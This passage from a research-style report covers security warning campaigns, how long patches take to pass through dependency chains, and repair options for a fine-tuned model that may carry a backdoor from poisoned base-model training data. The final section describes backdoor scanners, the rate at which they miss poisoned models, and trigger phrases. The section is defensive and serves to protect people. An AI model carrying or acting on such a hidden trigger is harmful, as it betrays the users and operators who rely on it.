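In January 2016, another team sent warnings about 35,832 websites and left 8,958 others as a control group. Most of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites, but 925 popular sites had a flaw in their own scripts. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 follow-up with more than 24,000 sites. Some of these ran outdated WordPress, and others had accidentally made their source code repositories public. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a more recent trial, in which researchers warned companies that were hosting PDF files that lure readers to harmful websites.

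| Problem | Repaired, warned | Repaired, not warned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 |
| Outdated WordPress, 2016 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 |
| Flaws in sites' own scripts, 2016 | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 |
| Exposed source code, 2017 | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 |
| Outdated WordPress, 2017 | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 |
| Clickbait PDFs | 29.6% | 6.1% | 23.5 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted different things over different periods (eight days for Heartbleed, six weeks in 2017). But the differences are large enough to be informative. It took about four warnings to get one extra PDF removed and about 40 to get one extra WordPress site repaired.

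WordPress owners who received no warning still repaired their sites fairly often, because they updated the program for other reasons. In the 2016 control group, 1,134 of 8,773 sites updated to a newer version that no longer had one of the flaws. Owners of the sites with faulty scripts had no such update to install and mostly didn't know about the flaw, so almost none repaired it without a warning.

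### Messages that never arrive

In the 2016 campaign, someone opened the detailed report for only 5.8% of the sites the researchers sent warnings about. Every email bounced for half of the WordPress sites they tried to reach through standard addresses such as "webmaster@", and WHOIS had no email address for about a fifth. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) notes bounce rates above 50% in several other studies.

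To find out what happened to the rest of the messages, Stock and colleagues sent some of their 2017 emails with an image that loaded from their server when someone opened the message. The emails linked to a full report on the flaw.

| | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the group | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Someone opened the email | 490 (32%) | 642 (27%) |
| They then opened the report | 129 (26% of the above) | 96 (15%) |
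| They then repaired the site | 96 (74% of the above) | 32 (33%) |

The number of opened emails is a minimum, because some mail programs block the images used to detect opening. Even so, most of the warnings that failed did so before anyone had read the report. Spam filters were partly responsible. Only 10% of the emails about exposed source code that went through Google's mail servers registered as opened, compared with 37% of those that went through most other providers.

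Better delivery through Google would have raised the repair rate by less than two percentage points. If those owners had opened the email as often as others did, about 130 more of the 1,548 would have seen it. Owners who opened the email repaired their sites 37% of the time, compared with 18% for those who didn't, so this would have added roughly 25 repairs.

Stock and colleagues also tried five other ways to reach 364 sites whose owners hadn't reacted. People opened the report after 17% of phone calls, 15% of letters, 13% of social media messages and 12% of messages sent through a site's contact form. None of the 91 emails to addresses listed on the sites worked. The whole effort took about 60 hours, and 19 owners repaired their sites after opening the report, an average of more than three hours of work per repair. The groups were too small to rank the channels reliably. *Snail Mail Beats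 Email Any Day* (2021) describes a proper randomised comparison, in which letters worked better than emails.

Warnings usually work badly when someone else has to pass them on. In another experiment in early 2016, researchers reported misconfigured firewalls either directly to network operators or to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles such reports for a country. Two days later, 9.8% of the operators who received a detailed email had begun repairs, compared with 3.1% when the researchers wrote to national CERTs and 1.4% when they asked US-CERT, the American government's team, to inform the other CERTs. One national CERT said it had received nothing from US-CERT. Results for industrial control systems exposed to the internet were similar, at 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%.

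Commercial intermediaries were no better. In the larger 2016 campaign, the five hosting providers with the most affected sites, 2,082 in total, didn't open a single report. *Make notifications great again* likewise found that writing directly to the operators of misconfigured name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into numbers, worked better than going through their customers.

*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports an exception, in which indirect warnings about another name-server flaw led to repairs on 54% of the servers, covering 98% of the affected domains. The gap suggests that a few large operators ran most of the domains. An intermediary may therefore be much more useful when it can repair many systems itself than when it only forwards the warning.

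Governments can also warn operators directly, as CISA began doing in 2023 when it told American organisations that their systems had flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. Counting the repairs that follow such warnings would not show how many the warnings caused, because some operators patch without being warned. In the Heartbleed experiment, more than a quarter of the unwarned operators had begun patching by the time the second emails went out.

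### Messages that recipients doubt or misunderstand

An unexpected email about a security flaw, with a link, looks a lot like a scam. Fourteen respondents to Stock and colleagues' survey mentioned that they didn't know the sender or had no reason to trust them, and ten had found the warning in their spam folder. Several advised putting all the details in the email instead of behind a link.

Stock and colleagues sent six versions of their warning email, varying the sender's name, the format and the tone, and adding a digital signature to one. These changes did little to increase repairs. For exposed source code, owners repaired 25.8% of sites after the plain version and 22.5% after the signed one. A friendlier first message with no technical details or links got slightly more people to request the report, but owners repaired only 20.4% of sites after that version. No version was significantly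 better than all the others.

Evidence on whether detailed messages work better than short ones is mixed. In the firewall experiment, detailed emails produced about 56% more repairs than short ones after two days, but the difference shrank over time and wasn't statistically significant. After the larger 2016 campaign, the researchers sent full details to the WordPress owners who had been in the control group. These owners repaired their sites less often than those who had received only a link, possibly because the extra links in the email set off spam filters. Translating the firewall warnings into German and Dutch made them less effective. Some recipients found it suspicious that an American university would write in their own language.

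Evidence that people can check does seem to convince them. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in eleven countries. Most looked for logs or a demonstration of the flaw, then examined the website themselves. They cared little about the warning's style or the sender's address. One dismissed senders' credentials because "a lot of people call themselves security researcher". The interviews show what recipients believe persuades them, which may differ from what actually does, but nearly all of them described this habit of checking.

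### Recipients who can't or won't repair

About two thirds of the WordPress owners who opened the full report in 2017 still left the flaw in place. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 of them and got 15 replies. Six didn't think a repair was necessary, some because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others weren't responsible for the site's content, had forgotten, or feared an update would break their plug-ins.

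Neglect explains some of the rest. Among sites where someone had opened the report, the ones later repaired had last published something new an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for the unrepaired ones. In the control group, the averages were close (119 days for repaired sites and 109 for unrepaired ones). Recent activity therefore seems to predict which sites are repaired after a warning, but not which are repaired without one.

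The hosting providers that Stivala and colleagues interviewed mostly received warnings and took them seriously. Almost all would remove a phishing page or malware, but they considered a flaw in a customer's website the customer's responsibility, and low hosting fees gave them little reason to help. The trial with clickbait PDFs may have gone so well because providers already accept that deleting harmful files is their job.

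People have the least incentive to repair their software when the harm falls on someone else. The team that tested the firewall warnings also warned operators whose servers attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic, but these warnings had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that operators had already ignored earlier notices about the same problem.

Some internet providers pressure such customers by cutting off most of their access until they act. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of quarantine as a remedy for weak incentives.

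Reminders take less effort but soon stop working. Among sites with exposed source code, the gap in repair rates between warned and unwarned sites grew from 7 percentage points after two weeks to 11 after four, with one reminder sent in between. A second reminder had no further effect. In the firewall experiment, a single reminder sent a month after the original email also had no effect.

### Warnings that come with the repair

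Besides sending alerts, GitHub's Dependabot can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's owner can accept with a click. The owner then doesn't have to look for the fixed version or edit any files.

People accept these requests far more often than they act on emails. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes a study of 2,904 JavaScript projects in which developers merged most of the security requests, often within a day. The severity of the flaw had little to do with how quickly they merged them. In a survey reported in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), 85% of developers agreed that they merge a request quickly if their automated tests pass and otherwise make the update by hand. Tests probably matter a great deal because they let a developer accept a change without studying it.

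These studies have no unwarned group for comparison, and people who use such a tool probably care more about updates than the average website owner. So the difference between "most" and the 24% for exposed source code can't all be attributed to convenience.

Dependabot also opens a lot of requests, more than 75 million in 2022 (about 200,000 a day) according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025). Many concern flaws that don't affect the project, for example in a package that developers use only for testing. This may be why developers in the 2022 survey took longer to answer security requests than other requests, according to the records, even though they said they gave security requests priority. GitHub has tried to reduce the volume. It expected one filter to remove about 15% of alerts for JavaScript packages, and Dependabot now stops opening requests in inactive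 projects.

### What might carry over to model owners

The closest evidence on model owners concerns a Hugging Face tool that works somewhat like Dependabot. Anyone can point it at a public model whose weights are in an unsafe file format. The tool converts the weights to the safer SafeTensors format and opens a pull request on the model's page. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, collected 43,596 of these requests. Owners had merged only 13.9% and left 83.5% open, even though merging takes one click. The share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

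Requests from Hugging Face's own staff were merged much more often, at 93%. This may be because owners trust the company, but staff could also have been merging requests in repositories they ran themselves.

Only 27 of the requests had any real discussion. People mainly worried about whether the converted file would behave like the original, and some reported files that crashed or gave worse results. Few fine-tunes are likely to have the automated tests that let software developers merge a change without much thought.

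Merging didn't always complete the repair either. In a separate sample of older models, 98.7% of the repositories that had adopted the new format also kept the unsafe file, so software that requested the old file could still load it. Website owners who patched Heartbleed but kept their old certificates made a similar mistake. A warning should list every step of the repair, including what to delete.

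These pull requests proposed a better format rather than reporting a flaw in the particular model, so a warning about a flaw might get more attention. But a fine-tune with an inherited backdoor needs retraining, which a pull request usually can't provide.

The rest is inference from websites to models. A message on Hugging Face goes to the right account without bouncing, which removes one of the biggest problems with email. But the account's owner may have left years ago, and the 83.5% of requests still open could reflect abandonment, distrust or indifference. The date of the owner's last upload would help distinguish these, since recent activity predicted which WordPress owners responded. If the owner of a widely used model has gone, the hub should warn the model's users instead.

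Direct messages should also work better than asking a base model's publisher to inform everyone downstream, unless the publisher can repair the downstream models itself. The message should name the recipient's model and include a test they can run. A fine-tune doesn't update itself when its parent changes, so few owners would make the repair without being told. The same was true of the sites with faulty scripts, where the warnings led to nearly all the repairs.

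The total may still be small. The 2017 emails raised the repair rate by between 2.3 and 11.1 percentage points. If Hugging Face had messaged the owners of the 419 fine-tunes of flagged models described earlier, with the same effect, there would have been between 10 and 47 extra repairs.

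## How long do software fixes take to pass through dependencies?

The website owners in those experiments could install a fix as soon as they decided to. Software developers often have to wait for someone else to update first, because the flawed code is in a library that one of their own libraries uses. The maker of a fine-tune is in a similar position when the flaw comes from the base model. Researchers have measured these waits for many thousands of software packages, which gives some idea of how long a repair might take to pass down a chain of models.

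### Why a fix has to wait

A program's *direct dependencies* are the packages its developer chose to use. Its *transitive dependencies* are the packages those depend on, directly or indirectly. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) examined projects that use npm, the package system for JavaScript. The median project in its GitHub sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, so developers never chose most of the packages they rely on.

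Suppose an online shop uses a payment package, which uses a networking package, which uses a logging package. Each developer has named one exact version of the package they use. The logging package's maintainer publishes a security fix on 1 March. The networking package's maintainer takes 40 days to release a version that includes it, the payment package's maintainer takes another 40, and the shop takes 40 more. The shop gets the fix on 29 June, although nobody took longer than six weeks. The total delay is the sum of the delays at each level:

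T = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

If the payment package's maintainer has lost interest, L₂ has no end, and the shop could wait forever.

Developers can avoid waiting for each maintainer in turn in two ways. The first is to ask for a range of versions, such as "any 2.x release from 2.3 onwards", so that the next build picks up the fix automatically. This is common in npm, but Java developers usually name an exact version (Google, 2021). Java's exact versions are "soft", which means the build software uses them only if no other version of the same package appears earlier in the dependency graph. The second way is therefore open to the shop's developer, who can name the fixed version of the logging package directly, but only if they know that their software depends on the package and that it has a flaw.

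### Half-lives and survival curves

A survival curve shows the share of systems, S(t), that still have a flaw t days after its publication. If people repair a constant fraction of the remaining systems each day, the curve has a half-life h, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 30 days, 12.5% of systems still have the flaw after 90 days and almost none after a year.

Real curves usually flatten before they reach zero. Suppose 10 of 100 systems have no maintainer, while the other 90 follow the 30-day half-life. The median repair time rises only from 30 days to 35, so it barely reflects the ten systems that still have the flaw a year later, and ten years later.

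Researchers also lose track of some systems before anyone repairs them. The usual method for dealing with this, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the shares that remained unrepaired on each date:

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here dᵢ is the number of repairs on date i and nᵢ is the number of unrepaired systems still under observation just before it. If operators repair 2 of 10 systems on day 10, survival is 0.8. If two more systems then go offline and operators repair 3 of the remaining 6 on day 20, survival is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The median repair time for the five repaired systems alone would be 20 days, but that figure leaves out the systems that nobody repaired. Several of the best-known software figures also leave out unrepaired systems.

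### Log4Shell

Conditions for a quick repair were unusually good after the Log4Shell flaw became public in December 2021, because the flaw was severe and widely reported and the fix was free. Google found that just over 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main repository for Java, had at least one version that depended on the flawed code. That was about 4% of the repository, whereas the median advisory there affects less than 0.1%. Google's earlier count, from 16 December, was 35,863 packages, or more than 8%, because it covered both Log4j components named in the original CVE record, and only one of them had the flaw.

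Only about 7,000 of the 35,863 packages used Log4j directly. In more than 80% of all the packages, the library was more than one level deep. Five levels was typical, and some packages had it nine levels deep. These depths come from the larger, uncorrected count, so they may differ somewhat for the 17,000.

Maintainers had released fixed versions of 4,620 packages, about 13% of those affected, in less than a week. Google called this a "massive effort", and it was fast for the repository, where only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been fixed. But a package counted as fixed once it had a release without the flaw, whether or not anyone had installed it.

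Maintainers also had to do the work more than once. According to *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026), the first patched version of Log4j, 2.15.0, did not fully protect some configurations, so 2.16.0 soon followed. The new version had to pass through the same chain of maintainers as the first. The open-source projects in that study took an average of 5.83 days to patch, but the Arduino IDE, a program for writing code for small circuit boards, took 12 days, partly because the first patch was incomplete.

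Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) studied the following years in *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats*. Counting from the release of version 2.17.0 on 17 December, they found that 72.67% of packages had moved to that version or a newer one within three months, and 95.07% within a year. These percentages appear to cover only the 2,210 packages that the researchers saw make the move, out of 10,650 they had collected. Some of the others may have started using Log4j after the fix, but any that never updated are left out. If all 10,650 had needed the update, the share that made it within three months would have been about 15%.

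Their comparisons between packages are more reliable. Packages that released new versions frequently tended to adopt the fix sooner (a correlation of 0.43). Packages that shipped the fix in a small patch release took a median of 10 days, compared with 109 days for those that shipped it in a major new version.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board predicted that unpatched copies of Log4j would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". Download figures so far are consistent with that. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports about 300 million Log4j downloads that year, of which 13%, or nearly 40 million, were of versions with the flaw. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* gives a later Sonatype figure of 42 million. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, the share of downloads with the flaw ranged from 8% to 29% across the ten countries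 with the most developers.

These figures come from Sonatype, which is well placed to count downloads because it runs Maven Central, but also sells tools for finding vulnerable components. Download counts are a poor measure of how many systems are at risk, since automated build software can fetch the same file many times a day. Still, safe versions had been available for almost four years, and tens of millions of requests for the unsafe ones can't all have come from a few neglected machines.

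### The delay at each level

Log4Shell is a single case, but Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues followed 2,676 vulnerabilities through more than 132,000 Java projects in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025). They recorded how far each project was from the flawed package. Level 0 is the flawed package itself, level 1 is a package that uses it directly, and so on.

| Level | Median days from the flaw's publication to a clean release | Median days between the last flawed release and the clean one |
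|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 62 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 334 | 40 |
| 3 | 355 | 41 |
| 5 | 676 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,822 | 41 |

On average, each extra level of dependency adds about six months to the median time a fix takes to pass through. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) gives a similar figure for the first level, where packages that used a vulnerable package directly took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix.

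Przymus and colleagues conclude that the delay accumulates across levels rather than coming from slowness at any one of them. This is only partly convincing, because averages, unlike medians, should add up. The average single-level delays from level 0 to level 5 total 569 days, but the average total delay at level 5 is 1,145. The right-hand column probably covers only the last gap between releases. If a package releases four versions that still contain the old dependency and then a clean one, only the fifth gap counts. The 40 days therefore looks more like the normal interval between releases than the time people take to respond.

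In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) linked 832 Java vulnerabilities to the projects that used the flawed packages. This gave 44,450 pairs of a vulnerability and an exposed project, and they found the date of the project's fix for 1,677 of them. About 85% of these fixes came after the vulnerability had appeared in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, although for about 82% of the vulnerabilities with complete dates, a fixed release of the package had existed before then.

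Most of the delay came before anyone started work. In the most common pattern, someone opened a request to update the package a median of 105 days after the vulnerability became public, and the project adopted the fix the same day. The researchers read a sample of 171 requests and related discussions, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. The others were routine updates that happened to include the fix. This suggests that most of these projects repaired the flaw without responding to the warning.

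Routine updates can be fast if software proposes them. Dependabot has a mode that opens a request whenever a new version of a package comes out, and another that waits for a published security advisory:

| Dependabot at the time of the fix | Share of fixes | Median days from release to adoption | Took over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes every new version | 8.5% | 10.4 | 31.0% |
| Evidence of security updates only | 32.3% | 73.2 | 46.9% |
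| No sign of use | 59.2% | 110.6 | 52.9% |

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 10 days and 111, since teams that set it up are likely to be more careful anyway. Even among those teams, nearly a third of the fixes took more than three months. All these figures leave out the 96% of exposed pairs for which Hasan and colleagues had no usable date, including any project that never updated.

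### Other ecosystems, and the effect of pinning

*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,077,946 JavaScript packages and found that 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies. On average, a fix arrived about four years and 11 months after the first vulnerable version. For nearly all of that time there was no public warning to respond to, because the vulnerabilities became public an average of about 19 days after the fix was available.

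A few flaws cause much of the exposure. Seven vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of all the cases Robinson and colleagues found, and 23 accounted for half. In Hasan and colleagues' data, the top 1% of vulnerabilities produced 38.6% of the exposure. Model families seem to be similarly concentrated, judging by the 161 ancestors that Ma and colleagues found. Faster repairs by a small number of publishers could therefore matter a great deal for both software and models.

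Flaws spread through dependencies even more widely in Java. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) found that only about 1% of roughly four million releases had a vulnerability of their own, but 46.8% had one in their dependencies. Many of those flaws do no harm because the program never calls the faulty part of the library. When *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) counted only Python packages whose code could reach the flaw, the number of alerts fell by 92%, leaving 312 packages. Some of the long delays may therefore be due to maintainers reasonably ignoring flaws that don't affect their software.

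Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, compared 2.9 million packages from npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and Cargo (Rust). Python packages updated their dependencies fastest overall, but Rust packages were the fastest to replace vulnerable ones.

Pinning, which means naming one exact version of a dependency, accounts for much of the difference between ecosystems in how long fixes take to spread. As with models, it blocks good updates as well as bad ones. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) uses "stale pin" for a package released with a pin to an old version when a newer one already exists.

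*Pinning Is Futile* simulated the trade-off for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. It pinned all their direct dependencies and recalculated what each would install at five dates over a year if nobody updated anything by hand. The average number of vulnerable dependencies rose by 27%, from 2.13 to 2.70. Pinning gave only modest protection against malicious updates, since automatic updates fell by just 18%. Pinning a direct dependency doesn't pin the packages it uses, and those make up most of the dependencies installed. A developer who updates the pins every month would do much better, but the stale pins in Java suggest that many don't.

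### How long organisations take

Package studies measure the time until a maintainer releases a clean version, but the companies that run the software still have to install it. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, and these should be everyone's top priority. Verizon's 2026 breach report studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully repaired only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

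*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days, based on data that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's report. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, from detection to repair, whereas Verizon's median is the time taken to repair a vulnerability fully. If each of ten machines has a 90% chance of being repaired by a certain day, independently of the others, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will be repaired by then.

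Despite the nine-day median in the Qualys survival curve, 35% of affected machines still had a vulnerability four weeks after it entered the catalogue, up from 27% the year before. At the end of the curve, 9% of cases, or about 47 million, had no repair in prospect. Abbasi attributes the slower repairs to volume. Cases grew almost eightfold in four years, and organisations couldn't keep up even though they repaired more than ever. Abbasi concludes that people can't patch much faster by hand, a conclusion that favours the automated tools Qualys sells, but the growth in volume is a plausible explanation.

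Attackers have sped up in the meantime. They got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew the entry point, up from 20%. According to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), Verizon found that attackers using AI can now break in within hours instead of months. That probably describes the fastest attacks rather than the typical one, but a 43-day median would still leave slower attackers plenty of time.

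New vulnerability reports are also arriving faster than people can process them. The median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 vulnerabilities from the CISA catalogue to patch, up from 11 the year before. CIS's *Security Stagflation* adds that backlogs have forced some bug-bounty programmes, which pay researchers for finding flaws, to close, including cURL's. Warnings about models will often go to people who already have too many software warnings to handle.

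### Packages in language-model projects

Language-model developers use ordinary software packages too. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models. Of the 33 that listed their dependencies in a file, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability.

Exact version pins were vulnerable less often than version ranges (19.8% against 28.5%), but these figures don't necessarily contradict the case against pinning, because the researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. Someone who installs the package today will normally get the newest version in the range, which may be safe, while a vulnerable pin always installs the vulnerable version.

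Only nine of the 52 repositories had merged a fix for a vulnerability. Those nine updated the affected package a median of 11 days after the fixed release, and the longest delay was 502 days. The 11-day median therefore describes a small group of active, popular projects and omits the 43 repositories with no merged fixes. The study's much-quoted figure of 56.2 months is the median time before anyone disclosed a vulnerability, and doesn't measure how quickly model developers respond.

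Some threats from models have ordinary software fixes. One vulnerability in the study was a flaw in PyTorch's function for loading weights, in versions up to 2.5.1, that let a malicious file run code even when it was loaded in a way people had thought safe. Operators could fix this by updating PyTorch, without changing their own models' weights.

### Would models take longer?

For flaws in the weights themselves, several differences between software and models affect the delay:

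| Difference | Likely effect on the delay |
|---|---|
| Software maintainers can often publish a compatible patch; the maker of a fine-tune may have to train again | Longer |
| A package can accept a range of versions; a fine-tune contains one fixed version of its base | Longer |
| A developer can override a flawed library deep in the chain; nobody can swap the base inside a finished fine-tune | Longer |
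| Many software projects have automated tests; few fine-tunes are likely to | Longer |
| A software project may have 150 transitive dependencies; a fine-tune usually has one parent | Shorter |
| Pinned packages wait for someone to act; an application that loads a model by name can get a corrected file at the next load | Shorter |

Retraining may add less time than expected. Suppose three makers in a row each wait 100 days before starting an update, as the most common pattern found by Hasan and colleagues suggests they might. If each update then takes one day, as in software, the last maker finishes after 303 days. If each takes two weeks of training and testing, the last maker finishes after 342 days, only 13% later.

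To update, a software maintainer has to change a version number, but the maker of a fine-tune has to find the old training data, pay for computing time and check that the new model still works. I expect this extra work and expense to raise the flat end of the survival curve, which represents people who never update, much more than it moves the median. Fine-tunes also have no routine update to carry the fix along unnoticed, which is how most of the Java projects got theirs.

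Applications that load a model by name, without specifying an exact version, are the main exception. They could get a corrected file at their next restart, perhaps within days. By comparison, Java projects without Dependabot took a median of 111 days to adopt a fixed package.

None of these studies timed the repair of model weights. Liu and colleagues measured packages. Casey and colleagues collected SafeTensors pull requests, which show how many owners accepted a change of file format, a much smaller job than retraining. Researchers could use Hugging Face's public histories to measure weight repairs directly. They could record when a publisher replaced a base model's flawed weights, then check when the maker of each declared fine-tune next uploaded new ones, keeping abandoned fine-tunes in the survival curve. They would also have to compare weights, because a new upload doesn't prove that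 its maker started from the corrected base.

Until someone does this, the Java figures are a reasonable guess at the best case for fine-tunes. The median was 355 days at the third level and 676 days at the fifth, which is the depth of IBM's Granite family. Many fine-tunes will probably be out of use by then.

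## What can a developer do once warned?

Suppose the company that runs SupportBot reads the warning about UniText and wants to act on it. It has a handful of staff, and its chatbot runs on Helpdesk-7B, the stranger's fine-tune of Lab-7B. The planted documents may have left a backdoor in both models. These are the company's options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Option | Flaws it suits | What the company needs |
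|---|---|---|
| Test for the flaw | Any with a known symptom | The trigger, or suitable test questions |
| Filter requests or restrict the chatbot | Backdoors, jailbreaks | A rule that catches the dangerous cases |
| Convert the file | Unsafe file formats only | An isolated computer |
| Return to an earlier version | Flaws that came with an update | A copy from before the update |
| Move the fine-tune to a corrected base | Flaws in the base | A corrected base with closely related weights |
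| Edit the weights | Backdoors with a known trigger, some unwanted knowledge | A specialist, and thorough tests |
| Fine-tune again | Flaws in the base | A corrected base and the training data |
| Withdraw the product | Any | Another way to serve customers |

### Quick measures

If the advisory gives the trigger, the company can try it on Helpdesk-7B several hundred times in an afternoon. Otherwise it can run a scanner that searches for unknown triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produces the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable on backdoors with more varied output, such as insecure code.

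A clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the scanner missed 12% of the poisoned models. If the company thought a backdoor was 50% likely beforehand, a clean scan lowers that to about 11% (0.5 × 0.12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5)). If a working backdoor would do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is still about $5,500, enough to justify more work.

Some scanners give only a hint of the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a model whose real trigger was a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but a developer would learn from them what kind of input to watch for.

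While it investigates, the company can block requests that contain the trigger and limit the chatbot to answering questions. It also has to check the documents the chatbot reads for the trigger, since an attacker could put it there.

An unsafe file is the easiest flaw to repair. The company loads the weights on an isolated computer, saves them in SafeTensors format, checks that the model gives the same answers when loaded from the new file, and deletes the old one. This does not remove a backdoor in the weights, because converting the file leaves their values unchanged.

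Returning to an earlier version works only if that version predates the flaw. If the laboratory trained Lab-7B 1.0 before anyone planted the documents in UniText, a Helpdesk model built on 1.0 would be unaffected by them, though it would lack any later fixes.

### Old adapters on a corrected base

Suppose the laboratory publishes a corrected Lab-7B. If Helpdesk-7B were an adapter instead of a full set of weights, the company could try attaching it to the new base. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

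y = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At a typical rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only B and A, so their adjustment is fitted to one particular W and the inputs its layer normally receives. A corrected base model has a different W in every layer, which also changes the inputs to later layers. If the matrices have the same shape as before, the adapter still loads without an error, but its adjustment may no longer fit.

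In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, one after another. At each stage they attached an adapter made for the original model. The adapter always worked worse than it had on the original, but the model did better with it than without it. The best of the four results came after the last stage, when the model had received the most extra training, so the amount of retraining is a poor guide to whether an adapter will still work.

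Average scores can also hide many changed answers. For *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that tag films the way a particular user would, then moved them from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, but 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. The adapters couldn't load on the next generation, Qwen3.5, which has fewer layers, different attention layers and a larger vocabulary.

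When an adapter fits the changed base model badly, the company can train it a little more instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues started from a mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base, and reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods they compared it with. Chen and colleagues used the old model as a teacher for a new adapter, which requires stored inputs but not the correct answers. On film tagging, the new adapter's accuracy was within 1.7 points of that of an adapter retrained on labelled data.

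Using the old model as a teacher is risky when that model has the flaw. The new adapter probably wouldn't learn a backdoor if none of the stored inputs contained the trigger, but it could easily learn a bias or an invented fact from the old model's answers.

### Moving a full fine-tune to a new base

Helpdesk-7B has its own full set of weights, but the company can still separate what the stranger's training changed. It subtracts the old base from the fine-tune, number by number, and adds the difference to the corrected base:

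Δ = fine-tune − old base

new fine-tune ≈ new base + Δ

If a weight was 0.50 in the old base and 0.53 in the fine-tune, fine-tuning added 0.03, so if the weight is 0.48 in the new base, its new value is 0.51. This calculation takes no training or data, only three sets of public weights, so the company could repair Helpdesk-7B even if the stranger had disappeared.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the method on language-specific fine-tunes of Llama 3.0 8B, which they moved to Llama 3.1. These are the scores on a multilingual knowledge test:

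| | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, fine-tuned | 30.8% | 29.0% | 43.2% |
| New model, no fine-tuning | 27.6% | 33.0% | 27.7% |
| New model plus the difference | 32.3% | 32.3% | 43.2% |

The transfer preserved the Turkish fine-tune's whole advantage but didn't help with Sinhala, where the new model was already better than the old fine-tune. Lin and colleagues also got uneven results when they transferred Meta's general assistant training from 3.0 to 3.1. The resulting model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own 3.1 assistant (83.3% against 80.5%) but was much worse at competition mathematics (29.9% against 50.3%).

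The method works best when the two bases are *linearly connected*, meaning that any blend of their weights works about as well as the models themselves. Lin and colleagues tested this with five training checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2 7B. The final checkpoint solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the previous checkpoint raised the score to 77.1%, better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly (75.5%). But adding the changes from fine-tuning a much earlier checkpoint lowered the score to 17.3%.

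This is a serious limitation for poisoned data. If the laboratory retrains Lab-7B from scratch on clean text, the new weights will probably be unrelated to the old ones, and the transfer will fail. If it patches the old model with a little extra training, the transfer will probably work, but the patch may not have removed the backdoor. The best case is that the laboratory restarts from a checkpoint it saved shortly before the poisoned text came in. The company should therefore ask how the laboratory corrected the model before trying the transfer.

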